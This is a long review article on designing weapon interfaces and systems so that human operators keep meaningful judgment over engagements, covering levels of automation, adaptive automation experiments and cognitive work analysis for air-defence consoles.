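# Interface and system design for preserving operator judgment over weapons

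## What a weapon interface has to let an operator do

A weapon interface consists of the displays and controls a person uses to watch and command a weapon. On an air-defence missile battery, it is a console with a radar picture, a list of detected objects and a launch control. On a small attack drone, it may be a handheld controller and a video feed. The operator is the person who uses the interface to select, authorise, supervise or stop an attack. An engagement is the sequence from choosing a target to the weapon's effect on it.

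Computers now carry out much of that sequence, and an operator can be formally in charge while only approving what a screen shows. The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, recounts the group's later argument that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without knowing what lies behind the cue, is not control in any substantive sense. Diplomats have argued over the wording ever since. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which, like the earlier phrase, doesn't specify what an engineer should put on a display.

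Much of the relevant experience comes from air defence, where speed pushed designers towards automation early. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how gun crews once found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles cost too much for that, so somebody had to match one or two missiles to each attacker, and computers gradually took over the matching. The Patriot missile system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, had some of the decision logic built in, and its operators supervise a process more than they work a weapon by hand.

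### One engagement, step by step

Hawley and colleagues picture the operator and the machine as a closed loop. Displays show the state of the equipment and the outside world, the operator perceives and decides, a hand moves a control, and the result comes back on the displays. Suppose that a missile battery is guarding an airfield and an object appears at the edge of its radar coverage. The loop then runs several times before anything explodes, and the operator's power over events differs each time. (Details vary between systems.)

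At detection, the operator sees little more than a new symbol. The controls at this stage set where the radar searches and what the screen filters out. The operator has little to prevent yet, but cannot judge an object that the radar misses or a filter hides.

The software then joins successive radar returns into a track, the system's running record of one object's position, motion and assigned identity. The display now shows the object's course, speed and height. An operator who notices an error in the record, such as two aircraft merged into one track, may be able to correct or drop the track before later steps rely on it.

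The system next tries to identify the object by comparing its path and speed with zones that reflect the known routes of civil and friendly aircraft. Some systems also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly platforms answer with a coded reply. The operator sees the result as a label, such as friend, unknown or hostile, and consults the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when the crew may fire. Many designs let the operator change the label, or at least hold fire while asking another unit. Catching a wrong label is probably the most useful thing an operator can do in this sequence, because every later step depends on the label being right.

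When several threats are in the air at once, something has to rank them as targets. *Meaning-less Human Control* includes a table of who acts at each stage, and for ranking it lists only the command computer, which applies parameters that people set beforehand. The operator sees the resulting queue and, depending on the design, can reorder it, hold fire on one track, or switch the engagement mode, the setting that determines which steps the machine takes alone and which wait for a person.

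The operating mode determines whether the operator or the system releases the weapon. In manual mode, the interceptor stays on its launcher until the operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. A refusal is sure to work only before launch, while the interceptor is still on its launcher.

During guidance, the operator watches two symbols converge or, with a camera-carrying weapon, sees the target grow in the picture. The operator can steer or re-aim the weapon only while the radio link holds and the weapon still accepts commands. Some weapons have a lock-on handoff, when the weapon's own tracker takes over the target the operator chose, and the operator may then have little to do but watch.

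To stop an attack after launch, the operator needs an abort command. Weapons differ widely in whether they allow one. An operator cannot recall a shell after firing it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) reports that most loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, are meant to work under human supervision, either through sensors and a communication link on the weapon or through outside surveillance. An abort can prevent a mistaken strike only if the operator notices the mistake and the command reaches the weapon before impact.

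### Consent, exception and the two errors

Designers have two basic ways of including a person in the release decision. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the operator stops it in time. Longer scales of automation place these at adjacent levels, but if the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, confusion or overwork, the weapon launches under management by exception and not under management by consent.

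Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace management by exception to factory management. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results. In the mid-1970s engineers applied the idea to people supervising automated processes, with a computer as the assistant.

Dekker and Woods gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers invented incidents from a future air traffic control system in which aircraft would mostly manage their own separation. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, and stepping in late meant taking over a situation that was already going wrong. A computer alert did not remove the dilemma, because somebody has to set its threshold, and the alert typically comes too early or too late.

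The distinction between an anomaly and an exception in air traffic control carries over well to weapons. An anomaly is an aircraft behaving oddly, while an exception, in Dekker and Woods's usage, is a judgment that whoever is handling the anomaly is handling it badly. An operator with a veto over a weapon has to judge whether the machine is handling a track badly, and a picture of the sky alone does not support that judgment.

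*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) recommends requiring the operator's consent, except where almost no time remains, because this keeps the operator engaged. The paper is an essay by staff of a human-factors contractor and reports no test of the recommendation. A test in civil aviation gives some reason to doubt that consent is safer. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios. In each one, either air traffic control's instructions contained incompatible goals or the automated flight systems carried them out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to refuse what the machine proposed. They were most likely to miss cases where the automation did more than they expected.

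*Meaning-less Human Control* argues that at machine speed, requiring an operator's approval amounts in practice to giving the operator a veto with a time limit. The two still differ formally, because a weapon that needs consent won't launch if the operator doesn't answer. But an operator with a few seconds to answer can do little more than look for an obvious reason to say no, which is roughly what a veto requires.

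A crew choosing a mode has to weigh two opposite errors. It can attack the wrong object, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft (mistakenly attacking one's own side is called fratricide), or it can fail to stop a real threat. Suppose a system scores every track from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a missile, and all missiles score above 60 and all friendly jets below 70. If the launch threshold is 70, no jet is at risk, but missiles that score between 60 and 70 get through. If the threshold is lowered to 60, the system fires at every missile, but also at any jet that scores between 60 and 70. No threshold can eliminate both errors as long as the scores for missiles and jets overlap.

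Changing the mode shifts the risk in much the same way. If the weapon needs the operator's consent to fire, hesitation protects a misidentified jet but exposes the airfield if the track is a missile. Waiting involves a similar trade-off. As Dekker and Woods put the standard view, more evidence makes for a better assessment, but the situation may meanwhile worsen until intervention is difficult or impossible. But better information can reduce both errors at once, for example when a display distinguishes jets from missiles more clearly.

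Patriot's combat record is the closest thing to field evidence for this trade-off. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars it successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. They also report an unacceptable number of fratricides, particularly in 2003, which they attribute to misclassified tracks. This evidence is loose because nobody knows how many missiles would have got through if Patriot had waited for approval each time.

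### What judgment requires

For the operator's judgment to be more than a formality, the interface has to provide relevant information, an understanding of what the machine is doing, enough time, and an effective way to refuse or stop. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that people usually assume air-defence operators are sufficiently aware of the situation and know enough about how the system selects threats to question its choices, but it found that neither assumption always holds. Boulanin and colleagues argue that once a weapon fires on a match between sensor data and a target profile, the user has no discretion left unless a supervisor has both the time and a mechanism to intervene. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, adopt a definition with similar requirements for AI in general, in which people make informed choices, in adequate time, that influence the system.

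A screen full of data does not necessarily give an operator the relevant information. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) uses the standard division of situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A display that shows an aircraft's height but not whether it is climbing or descending supports the first level, but the operator has to work out the third in their head.

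An operator understands the machine when they can tell which mode it is in, what it is about to do and why. Puscas describes this as observability (the operator can monitor the system's status) and predictability (the operator understands how it behaves), and adds directability (the operator can influence it). The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Puscas warns against taking this to mean that interfaces should be simple, since many specialists think that a simpler screen only hides the system's complexity from the people supervising it.

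The operator has to be able to find the control for refusing, the system has to obey it, and the command has to take effect before the harm occurs. A veto button that works only until launch gives the operator a formal way to refuse, but they can't use it to stop an error that the display shows only after launch.

### A hypothetical time budget

Time is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. The figures that follow are hypothetical and describe no real system.

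A missile flies at 300 metres per second, and a radar detects it 24 kilometres away. It will arrive in 24,000 ÷ 300 = 80 seconds. Forming a reliable track takes 10 seconds, and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target. That leaves 80 − 10 − 20 = 50 seconds to identify the missile and decide whether to intercept it.

Fifty seconds is generous, and it is also an upper limit, because the calculation assumes an interception directly over the airfield. Intercepting the missile three kilometres out leaves 10 seconds less. If five such missiles arrive together and one operator takes them in turn, the operator has 10 of the original 50 seconds for each.

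The window for judgment also shrinks proportionally faster than the warning time, because tracking and interceptor flight still take 30 seconds. If the system detects the missile at 12 kilometres instead of 24, the warning halves to 40 seconds, but the time for judgment falls from 50 seconds to 10. Doubling the missile's speed has the same effect. At five times the speed of sound, roughly 1,700 metres per second, the missile would cover 24 kilometres in about 14 seconds, which is less than tracking and interceptor flight require. People could then exercise judgment only beforehand, when they chose the mode and the criteria for firing.

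Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto a computer solution, in what she calls a highly complex management-by-exception system. Human attention is neither constant nor consistent, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, and an operator who has watched a quiet screen for hours needs part of that time just to work out what is going on.

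A dependable abort would give the crew more time for judgment, because they could launch early and use most of the interceptor's 20-second flight to decide whether to call it off. They would waste an interceptor each time they called one off, and the outcome would be much worse if the abort failed.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a design meets these requirements. Theory can explain why supervisors tend to miss faults, but seldom how often they will. Written requirements show what a military asked for, which may differ from what it received. Accident investigations examine real weapons and deaths, but they start from failures and don't count the times the same display worked well. Later readers can also draw opposite lessons from the same accident. Boulanin and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988,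 as an example of operators trusting automation too little, while Puscas cites it as an example of trusting it too much. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single design change, but the participants usually know that nobody will die. Field observation shows what crews do with the weapons they actually have, but it often relies on footage that one side chose to release, and there is rarely anything to compare it to. Stress tests in simulators and exercises come closest to combining measurement with the pressure of combat, but the threats are scripted and the crew knows it is a test.

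## Theory and tests of levels of automation and adaptive automation

Management by consent and management by exception are neighbours on a longer scale that two engineers devised for underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing how people control undersea vehicles, and the arms and sensors on them, from a distance. Their scale has ten levels of automation, a level being how much of a task the machine does. Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's later version of it to discuss air defence. Paraphrased, it runs as follows:

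1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists the available actions.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one action.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the operator approves.
6. It carries out the recommendation unless the operator vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the operator.
8. It acts, and informs the operator only on request.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether the operator hears about it.
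10. It acts alone and takes no account of the operator.

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. From level 7 upwards, the operator learns of an action only afterwards, if at all. Levels 7, 8 and 9 all leave the decision to the machine and differ only in what the operator finds out, so the scale combines two things that a designer could set separately. The scale also ranks the levels without measuring the distance between them. Moving from level 2 to 3 shortens the list of options, while moving from 5 to 6 means that the machine acts, instead of waiting, when the operator freezes.

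For weapons, a bigger gap is that the scale covers choosing and carrying out an action but not how the operator forms a view of the situation. A console can be rated level 5 whether or not its operator understands what is on the screen.

### Four stages instead of one

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels of automation separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system therefore has four levels, one for each stage. For instance, a console might track aircraft automatically and leave every later step to the crew.

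*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) applies the model to one fielded system, THAAD, which the US Army uses to intercept ballistic missiles.

| Stage | Typical air-defence function | Level of automation on THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Searching with radar and forming tracks | Relatively high |
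| Analysing information | Working out what each track is and where it is going | Relatively high |
| Choosing an action | Ranking threats and matching interceptors to them | Relatively high |
| Carrying it out | Launching | Low |

The ratings are broad, and they rest on a description from a defence-industry website, not on measurements of crews at work. But they do show that the operator controls the launch only after the machine has prepared nearly everything the launch decision depends on. For decisions about lethal force, the same paper recommends only a moderate level of automation at the choosing stage, with the operator involved in the steps leading up to the decision as well as the decision itself. By that standard, THAAD's third stage looks too automated, even though a person decides whether to launch.

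Choosing the right level of automation for each stage takes judgment. Hawley and colleagues report that the model's main considerations are how reliable the automation is, what happens if it fails, and how it affects the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skills. They also report the argument that designers should keep people actively involved even where full automation would, in theory, perform better. Experiments can test whether giving up that performance brings any benefit, and the most direct evidence comes from cases where the machine gives bad advice.

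### When the machine is wrong

In an early air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990), described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, participants identified and engaged targets with help that was sometimes wrong. Some received information about a target's status, and others received a recommended identification. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested the same idea more thoroughly with students. Each participant saw a simulated battlefield map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters, and had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Three others automated more of the decision. One ranked all the pairings, one showed the best three,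 and one showed only the best. The decision aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

When the advice was right, all the aids helped and participants decided faster. The decision aids helped more than the plain list, and the single recommendation helped most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three decision aids but not with the plain list. The fall was steeper with the aid that was right 80% of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's explanation is that people check a usually reliable aid less, whereas someone using a plain list still has to weigh the options with the raw data in view.

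The ranked list misled people even though it withheld no options, so ordering the threat queue on a weapon display by danger is probably enough to influence the operator's choice.

Some invented figures show how an average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose operators choose correctly 85% of the time unaided, 95% of the time with right advice, and 40% of the time with wrong advice. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, they score 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%, about the same as without it. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, they score about 92%, which looks like a clear success, but they still choose correctly only 40% of the time when the aid is wrong. If they checked the better aid less and that figure fell to 20%, the average would drop by only one point. An acceptance test that reported only average accuracy would hardly show the change, even if the additional errors involved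 airliners.

Showing operators contextual information may reduce the harm from imperfect automated advice without removing the advice. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (Rovira, Cross and colleagues, 2014) reports this effect in a task that involved quickly reassigning surveillance assets.

Endsley and Kaber (1999) studied what happens when automation stops working and the operator has to take over. Thirty students performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which divided monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it differently between student and machine. Automating implementation helped performance most, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, students recovered less well if they had had no part in implementation. This is some reason to treat the hands-on part of an engagement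 as more than button-pressing.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, including this one, to test whether more automation brings better routine performance and worse recovery from failures. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with the results using Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.51), worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34, from nine experiments) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). The effect on perceived workload was mixed.

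The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choosing, where the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This result is the best-known support for keeping people involved in the choice, but at most three of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is based on very little data. The method is also coarse because it records only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

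The recovery figure is also hard to apply to weapons because it describes complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the job by hand. An operator is likely to notice when an aid stops working, but may have no sign that anything is wrong when it labels an airliner hostile. The meta-analysis counted following bad advice under situation awareness, where the correlation was weaker. The Rovira experiment is more relevant to misidentified tracks, although it is only one experiment with students.

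### Changing the level during use

The studies so far compare fixed levels of automation. Adaptive automation changes the level during use, so that the machine takes on more work when the operator is overloaded and hands it back when the workload drops. Handing work back matters too, because operators' attention slips when they have too little to do. The main difficulty is finding a reliable indicator of when to switch.

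Events are the simplest trigger for adaptive automation. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski give the examples of a hostile missile that the crew has not engaged by a certain distance, and a track still unidentified when it crosses a set range from the ship. Someone has to foresee such events, and they don't measure how busy the operator is.

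Software can also estimate workload from what is on the screen. De Greef and Arciszewski count the tracks and give more weight to those that are unknown, suspect or hostile. They tested this on 18 university students at a simplified naval console. The scenarios had 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way, and the students rated their workload higher with each increase. This supports using the count as a rough guide, although it gives the same estimate for a veteran and a novice.

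Measuring performance accounts for differences between operators but is slow. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put the lag at tens of seconds to many minutes. The crew in the earlier time budget had 50 seconds to judge an incoming missile, so the signal to help might come after most of that time had passed. Many laboratory studies get their measurements from an artificial second task, which would be hard to justify on a real console.

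De Greef and Arciszewski instead have the machine keep its own identification of every track alongside the operator's. They treat a growing number of disagreements, together with slow responses to alerts, as a sign that the operator is falling behind. This seems risky for a weapon, because an operator who correctly rejects several wrong labels produces the same disagreements as one who has stopped keeping up, and could lose control of those tracks when the machine's judgment is worst. The chapter acknowledges that operator and machine will sometimes legitimately disagree.

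Physiological measures such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity are the other candidates for triggering adaptive automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect them to give a faster signal than performance does. De Greef and Arciszewski object that the body also reacts late, and that people can show strain while performing well because they are trying harder. Both groups see a case for combining triggers.

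Several experiments have found benefits from adaptive automation. Hilburn and colleagues (1997) gave military air traffic controllers an aid that suggested descent paths. Measures of pupil size and heart rate indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment closer to weapons work, in which 16 young adults supervised one air vehicle and one ground vehicle on simulated reconnaissance missions. The participants identified targets, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched for changes on a map. Each completed twelve five-minute missions: four without automation, four in which target-recognition software took over identification halfway through, and four in which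 it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

| Measure in the second half of the mission | Manual | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (overall, out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between fixed and adaptive automation was statistically significant for map changes and workload, but not for the situation questions.

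The 15-percentage-point advantage of adaptive over fixed automation is large but puzzling, because participants in both conditions received almost the same help. Nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment and with the same function as in the fixed condition. Giving help only to those who need it can hardly explain the gap if almost everyone got it, and leaving out the people who did not trigger the aid made no difference to the results. The experiment gives good evidence that taking identification off a busy person's hands frees attention for other things, but weak evidence that adapting the level of automation produced the benefit.

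The experimenters also didn't vary how often the software was right, so the design can't show whether adaptation protects people against bad advice. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* points out that this and a similar study with several robots were also limited because they adapted only one robot's autonomy or the automation of a single task.

The naval work had more relevant participants. De Greef and Arciszewski report a trial in which four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy ran scenarios of about 20 minutes at a realistic workstation. They had to identify contacts and defend a simulated ship, sometimes among civilian traffic. Performance was clearly better when the console adapted, but the participants' trust and their ratings of their own workload did not change, which is odd for a scheme meant to relieve workload. The sample was small,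 but the participants were professionals doing something close to their job.

### Who controls the change

Changing the level of automation changes what the operator is responsible for, so it matters who makes the change. In adaptive automation the system does, while in adaptable automation the operator does, either during use or by setting conditions beforehand. Patriot operators who switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode are using a simple adaptable scheme. Hawley and colleagues, however, use "adaptive" for schemes in which the operator chooses, so the term alone does not establish who makes the change.

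If the system changes the level of automation, the operator may not know what it will do next, and some operators will resent a computer that decides when they need help. If the operator makes the change, they have an extra task when they are already overloaded, and De Greef and Arciszewski think they would very likely neglect it. Setting conditions before a mission moves some of that work to a quieter time, as in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter crews that passed simulator and flight tests. But planners must then foresee the situations in which the settings will apply.

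Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite early evidence that delegating tasks to automation helps people who supervise several vehicles, but they doubt whether the benefit would last under heavy workload and stress. They recommend that early adaptive systems either ask permission before raising the level of automation or announce that they will raise it unless the operator objects. These are management by consent and management by exception, applied to the level of automation instead of the weapon. To protect the crew, however, they would let a specific defensive response start without permission.

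The Dutch console sets levels separately for each task and track, so the operator can handle a doubtful aircraft personally and leave a dozen obvious ones to the machine. At the ADVICE level, the operator can press a key to see the machine's assessment. At CONSENT, the machine also flags where its assessment differs from the operator's, but unlike in management by consent, it does not request approval to act. At VETO, it acts and alerts the operator, who can intervene. At SYSTEM, it takes over the task entirely. Setting levels by task and track seems to suit weapons better than one switch for the whole console, because the operator's doubts usually concern particular tracks. However, the operator has to remember, or be able to see, who is responsible for each one.

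In the drone experiment, participants heard and read a message that the recognition software was now available. The software then stayed on until the mission ended, so participants never had to notice that a task had come back to them. For a weapon crew, missing the return of a task is arguably more dangerous than missing the start of automation, because a track could then have nobody watching it.

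### Are levels any use to a designer?

Levels of automation are now used well outside the laboratory. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, lists them. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy and that designers look instead at how people and machines share particular functions across command echelons and mission phases. In 2013 Bradshaw and colleagues called it one of the "deadly myths" of autonomous systems that levels provide a sound scientific basis for planning them.

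In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning criticize the evidence in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. Only four of its 18 experiments included participants who were not students, and those four show no consistent pattern. For routine performance, one found a strong negative correlation with automation, one found a strong positive correlation, and two found none. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no difference to the operators' routine performance or workload. It improved their situation awareness, which is the reverse of the usual prediction.

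This is a fair objection to treating the student results as a law, but it doesn't overturn them. Only one of these five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed. It found no statistically significant difference, which does not rule out an effect. Olson and Sarter's study also suggests that expertise is not a reliable defence, since professional pilots in it approved actions they should have refused.

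Jamieson and Skraaning's examples from practice are harder to answer. Several airlines taught pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels and then dropped it, because pilots combine autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in ways that do not fit a single ranking. At a drilling-industry workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. An air-defence console may well be closer to a cockpit than to the controlled conditions of an experiment, since its filters, identification rules and engagement mode can all change what the machine does on its own.

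David Kaber, who ran some of the original experiments with Endsley, defends levels of automation but accepts that the findings are inconsistent. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he wants finer-grained levels and more realistic research, and would keep the best tool designers have until a replacement exists. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly.

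The critics seem right that a system's level of automation is a poor basis for predicting how often a missile crew will catch a wrong label. The four stages work better as a way of describing a console, because they make a designer account for each function separately. THAAD's profile, for example, includes information that the phrase "a human authorises the launch" leaves out. But describing how functions are divided between operator and machine leaves much of the interface undecided. Jamieson and Skraaning had this problem when planning highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should handle that exchange or the whole crew should follow it. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels.

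## Deriving displays from an analysis of the operator's work

In cognitive work analysis, the analyst describes the work before considering what to automate. Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed the method in Denmark from research on nuclear power plants, and the engineer Kim Vicente later set it out in five steps. Rasmussen and Vicente looked for the limits that any effective way of working has to respect, so that operators could choose their own way within them. By contrast, a study of current practice shows how crews cope with the equipment they already have, and designers who start from a new technology tend to decide how crews ought to work.

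Chalmers, Burns and Bryant (2001), in *A work domain analysis of shipboard Command and Control*, describe the five steps. For a ship's air defence, they would run roughly as follows:

1. Describe the work domain: what the ship, its surroundings and other vessels and aircraft make possible or rule out, whoever is at the controls.
2. List the tasks, such as identifying a track before it comes too close.
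3. Find the strategies for each task. A crew might identify a track by its route, its IFF reply, a radio call or a look through binoculars.
4. Divide the work among crew members and machines.
5. Work out what skills the people will need.

The designer considers levels of automation only at the fourth step, after learning what each task is for and how else someone could do it.

### From purpose to launcher

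The main tool for the first step is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at several levels, from its purposes at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. Links between neighbouring levels connect ends to means, so the items linked above a given item explain why it is there, and those linked below explain how the system achieves it. An item can have several links in either direction, since a radar can serve several purposes and one purpose may need several pieces of equipment.

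A hierarchy for an imaginary air-defence station might look like this:

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the ship without harming others |
| Principles | Risk of being hit against risk of hitting an innocent aircraft; time left against time needed |
| Processes | Detecting, tracking, identifying, warning by radio, intercepting |
| Capabilities | Radar coverage, IFF and radio range, interceptor speed and reach |
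| Physical form | Position and condition of the radar, antennas and launcher; position and appearance of the aircraft |

The system is meant to protect the ship without harming others. The launcher protects the ship by intercepting attackers. To avoid harming others, the crew has to identify an aircraft before firing at it, which takes a radar, IFF equipment, a radio and some time. The time available depends on the aircraft's speed, which the radar measures, and on the interceptor's flight time, which is a property of the weapon. A console with a separate readout for each piece of equipment therefore lacks a display of how long the crew can keep trying to identify the aircraft.

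Suppose an unidentified aircraft will reach the ship in 60 seconds and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to meet it there. The crew then has 40 seconds before the last useful launch. A radio warning, with a pause for the answer, takes 25 seconds, so the crew has to start the call within 15 seconds. The console could show the 40 seconds as a shrinking bar beside the track, with a 25-second block inside it for the call. The operator could then see when the time to start the call was running out.

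Tracing the IFF equipment up the abstraction hierarchy shows another gap in the display. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile or have a broken transponder, or the ship's own equipment may have failed, but the display labels the aircraft "unknown" in all three cases. Witt, Grandt and Küttelwesch used abstraction hierarchies to work out what different operators need to know about a ship's sensors. They note that how one operator configures the sensors significantly affects the picture the anti-air warfare officer relies on.

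### Showing limits and relations

Ecological interface design puts such relations on the screen. "Ecological" refers to the operator's working environment. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed the approach as an alternative to displays with one indicator for each sensor. They argued that nobody in a complex plant can directly see the properties that matter for the operator's goals, so the interface has to make them visible.

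The approach draws on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little thought. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar situation and applies a known response. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the operator has to reason from how the system works.

A display built around a fixed procedure mainly supports the rule-based kind. It might take the operator through an IFF query, a comparison with known air routes and a radio warning, and recommend treating the aircraft as hostile if all three come back negative. This is quick and hard to get wrong in the situations its designers had in mind. But if an electrical fault disables the ship's IFF equipment and radio together, any aircraft off the usual routes fails all three checks, and the procedure steers the crew towards attacking it. A display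 that tied each check to the equipment behind it would show that every aircraft had stopped answering at the same moment. Its designer would need to include the link between a reply and the equipment that receives it, but would not need to foresee the fault. If the analyst leaves a relation out of the model, the display cannot help with events that depend on it.

### Canadian frigates and Australian air power

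Chalmers and colleagues spent a year applying the first step to Canada's Halifax-class frigates. They read manuals and doctrine, interviewed crew members and trainers, watched exercises in a simulator and in harbour, and joined a frigate for three days of exercises at sea. *Work domain model to support shipboard Command and Control*, an early paper on the project, reports 38 models.

The models cover the frigate, the natural environment and a generic "external entity", which can stand for any other ship, aircraft or missile. They separate hard limits, which are physical, from soft ones, such as rules of engagement, which a crew can break but shouldn't. A weapons display that included only hard limits would show which targets the crew could hit, but not whether it was allowed to hit them.

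The analysis produced 132 information requirements. The frigate's sensors already supplied most of the information at the lowest levels, though it rarely appeared on a single display. Information at the higher levels, such as a contact's probable intent, was missing. In a one-day review, the team found that the US Navy's TADMUS decision-support displays covered only a small part of the model. Chalmers and colleagues caution that operators do not necessarily need everything a display leaves out.

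*A Work-Centred Approach to Seeding the Development of Design Concepts* (Chalmers and Lamoureux, 2005) took the frigate work as far as a proposed interface. Three teams of operators described the hardest situations they had faced. Four analysts placed each statement on a grid of the five levels of abstraction against seven scales, from the whole world down to small components. They also traced each statement on a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing that something needs attention to acting on it, including the shortcuts experts take. One statement concerned how much danger the frigate should accept to protect a ship it was escorting. The analysts classed this as a matter of principle because no definite process governs it.

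One of the resulting concepts is a timeline of radar contacts, electronic-warfare data, intercepted communications and visual sightings. The operator can link entries that seem to concern the same object and replay the evidence as it came in. The timeline looks well suited to questioning an identity label, since it would show whether the label rested on several recent reports or one old one. But it is a design proposal, without measurements of how operators perform using it.

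The decision ladders also led to many proposals for automation, including one for choosing which weapon to use against a threat. Chalmers and Lamoureux warn that such automation may leave operators less skilled and less able to solve new problems. Cognitive work analysis can therefore lead to a design that takes judgment away from the operator, depending on how designers use the results.

Neelam Naikar and colleagues at Australia's defence science organisation have focused on the method itself and on uses other than displays. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan) proposes a procedure for the first step and illustrates it with an ordinary home. *Analysing activity in complex systems with cognitive work analysis* (Naikar, Moylan and Pearce, 2006) offers guidelines for the second. Naikar and other co-authors used the method to design a team for a new kind of military system that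 was still in development. Treadwell and Naikar (2014) modelled Australia's whole air combat capability, and the model helped clarify how concepts such as goals, missions and roles relate to one another. These projects suggest that the method can be used on large military systems, but they don't test whether operators make better decisions with displays derived from it.

### Tests against other displays

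In *Interface design for engagement planning in anti-air warfare*, Groskamp, van Paassen and Mulder (2005) applied ecological design to something close to a weapon station. They built displays to help a ship's operators plan engagements under heavy workload, and ran a first experiment with the displays.

The clearest figures come from land warfare. *RAPTOR* (Hall, 2009) tested a prototype display for battalion commanders. One part shows friendly and enemy strength as two bars, joined by a line that shows the difference, and plots their ratio over time against the plan. The comparison display was modelled on the US Army's existing system, which presents much of its information as text reports behind menus. Sixteen officers, nearly all with combat experience, each used one of the two displays to command a simulated desert attack and a simulated raid on a town.

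| Average result | RAPTOR | Comparison display |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct in a situation report (of 22) | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Time to complete the report | 198 s | 363 s |
| Critical questions answered correctly (of 4) | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Time to answer a critical question | 38 s | 108 s |
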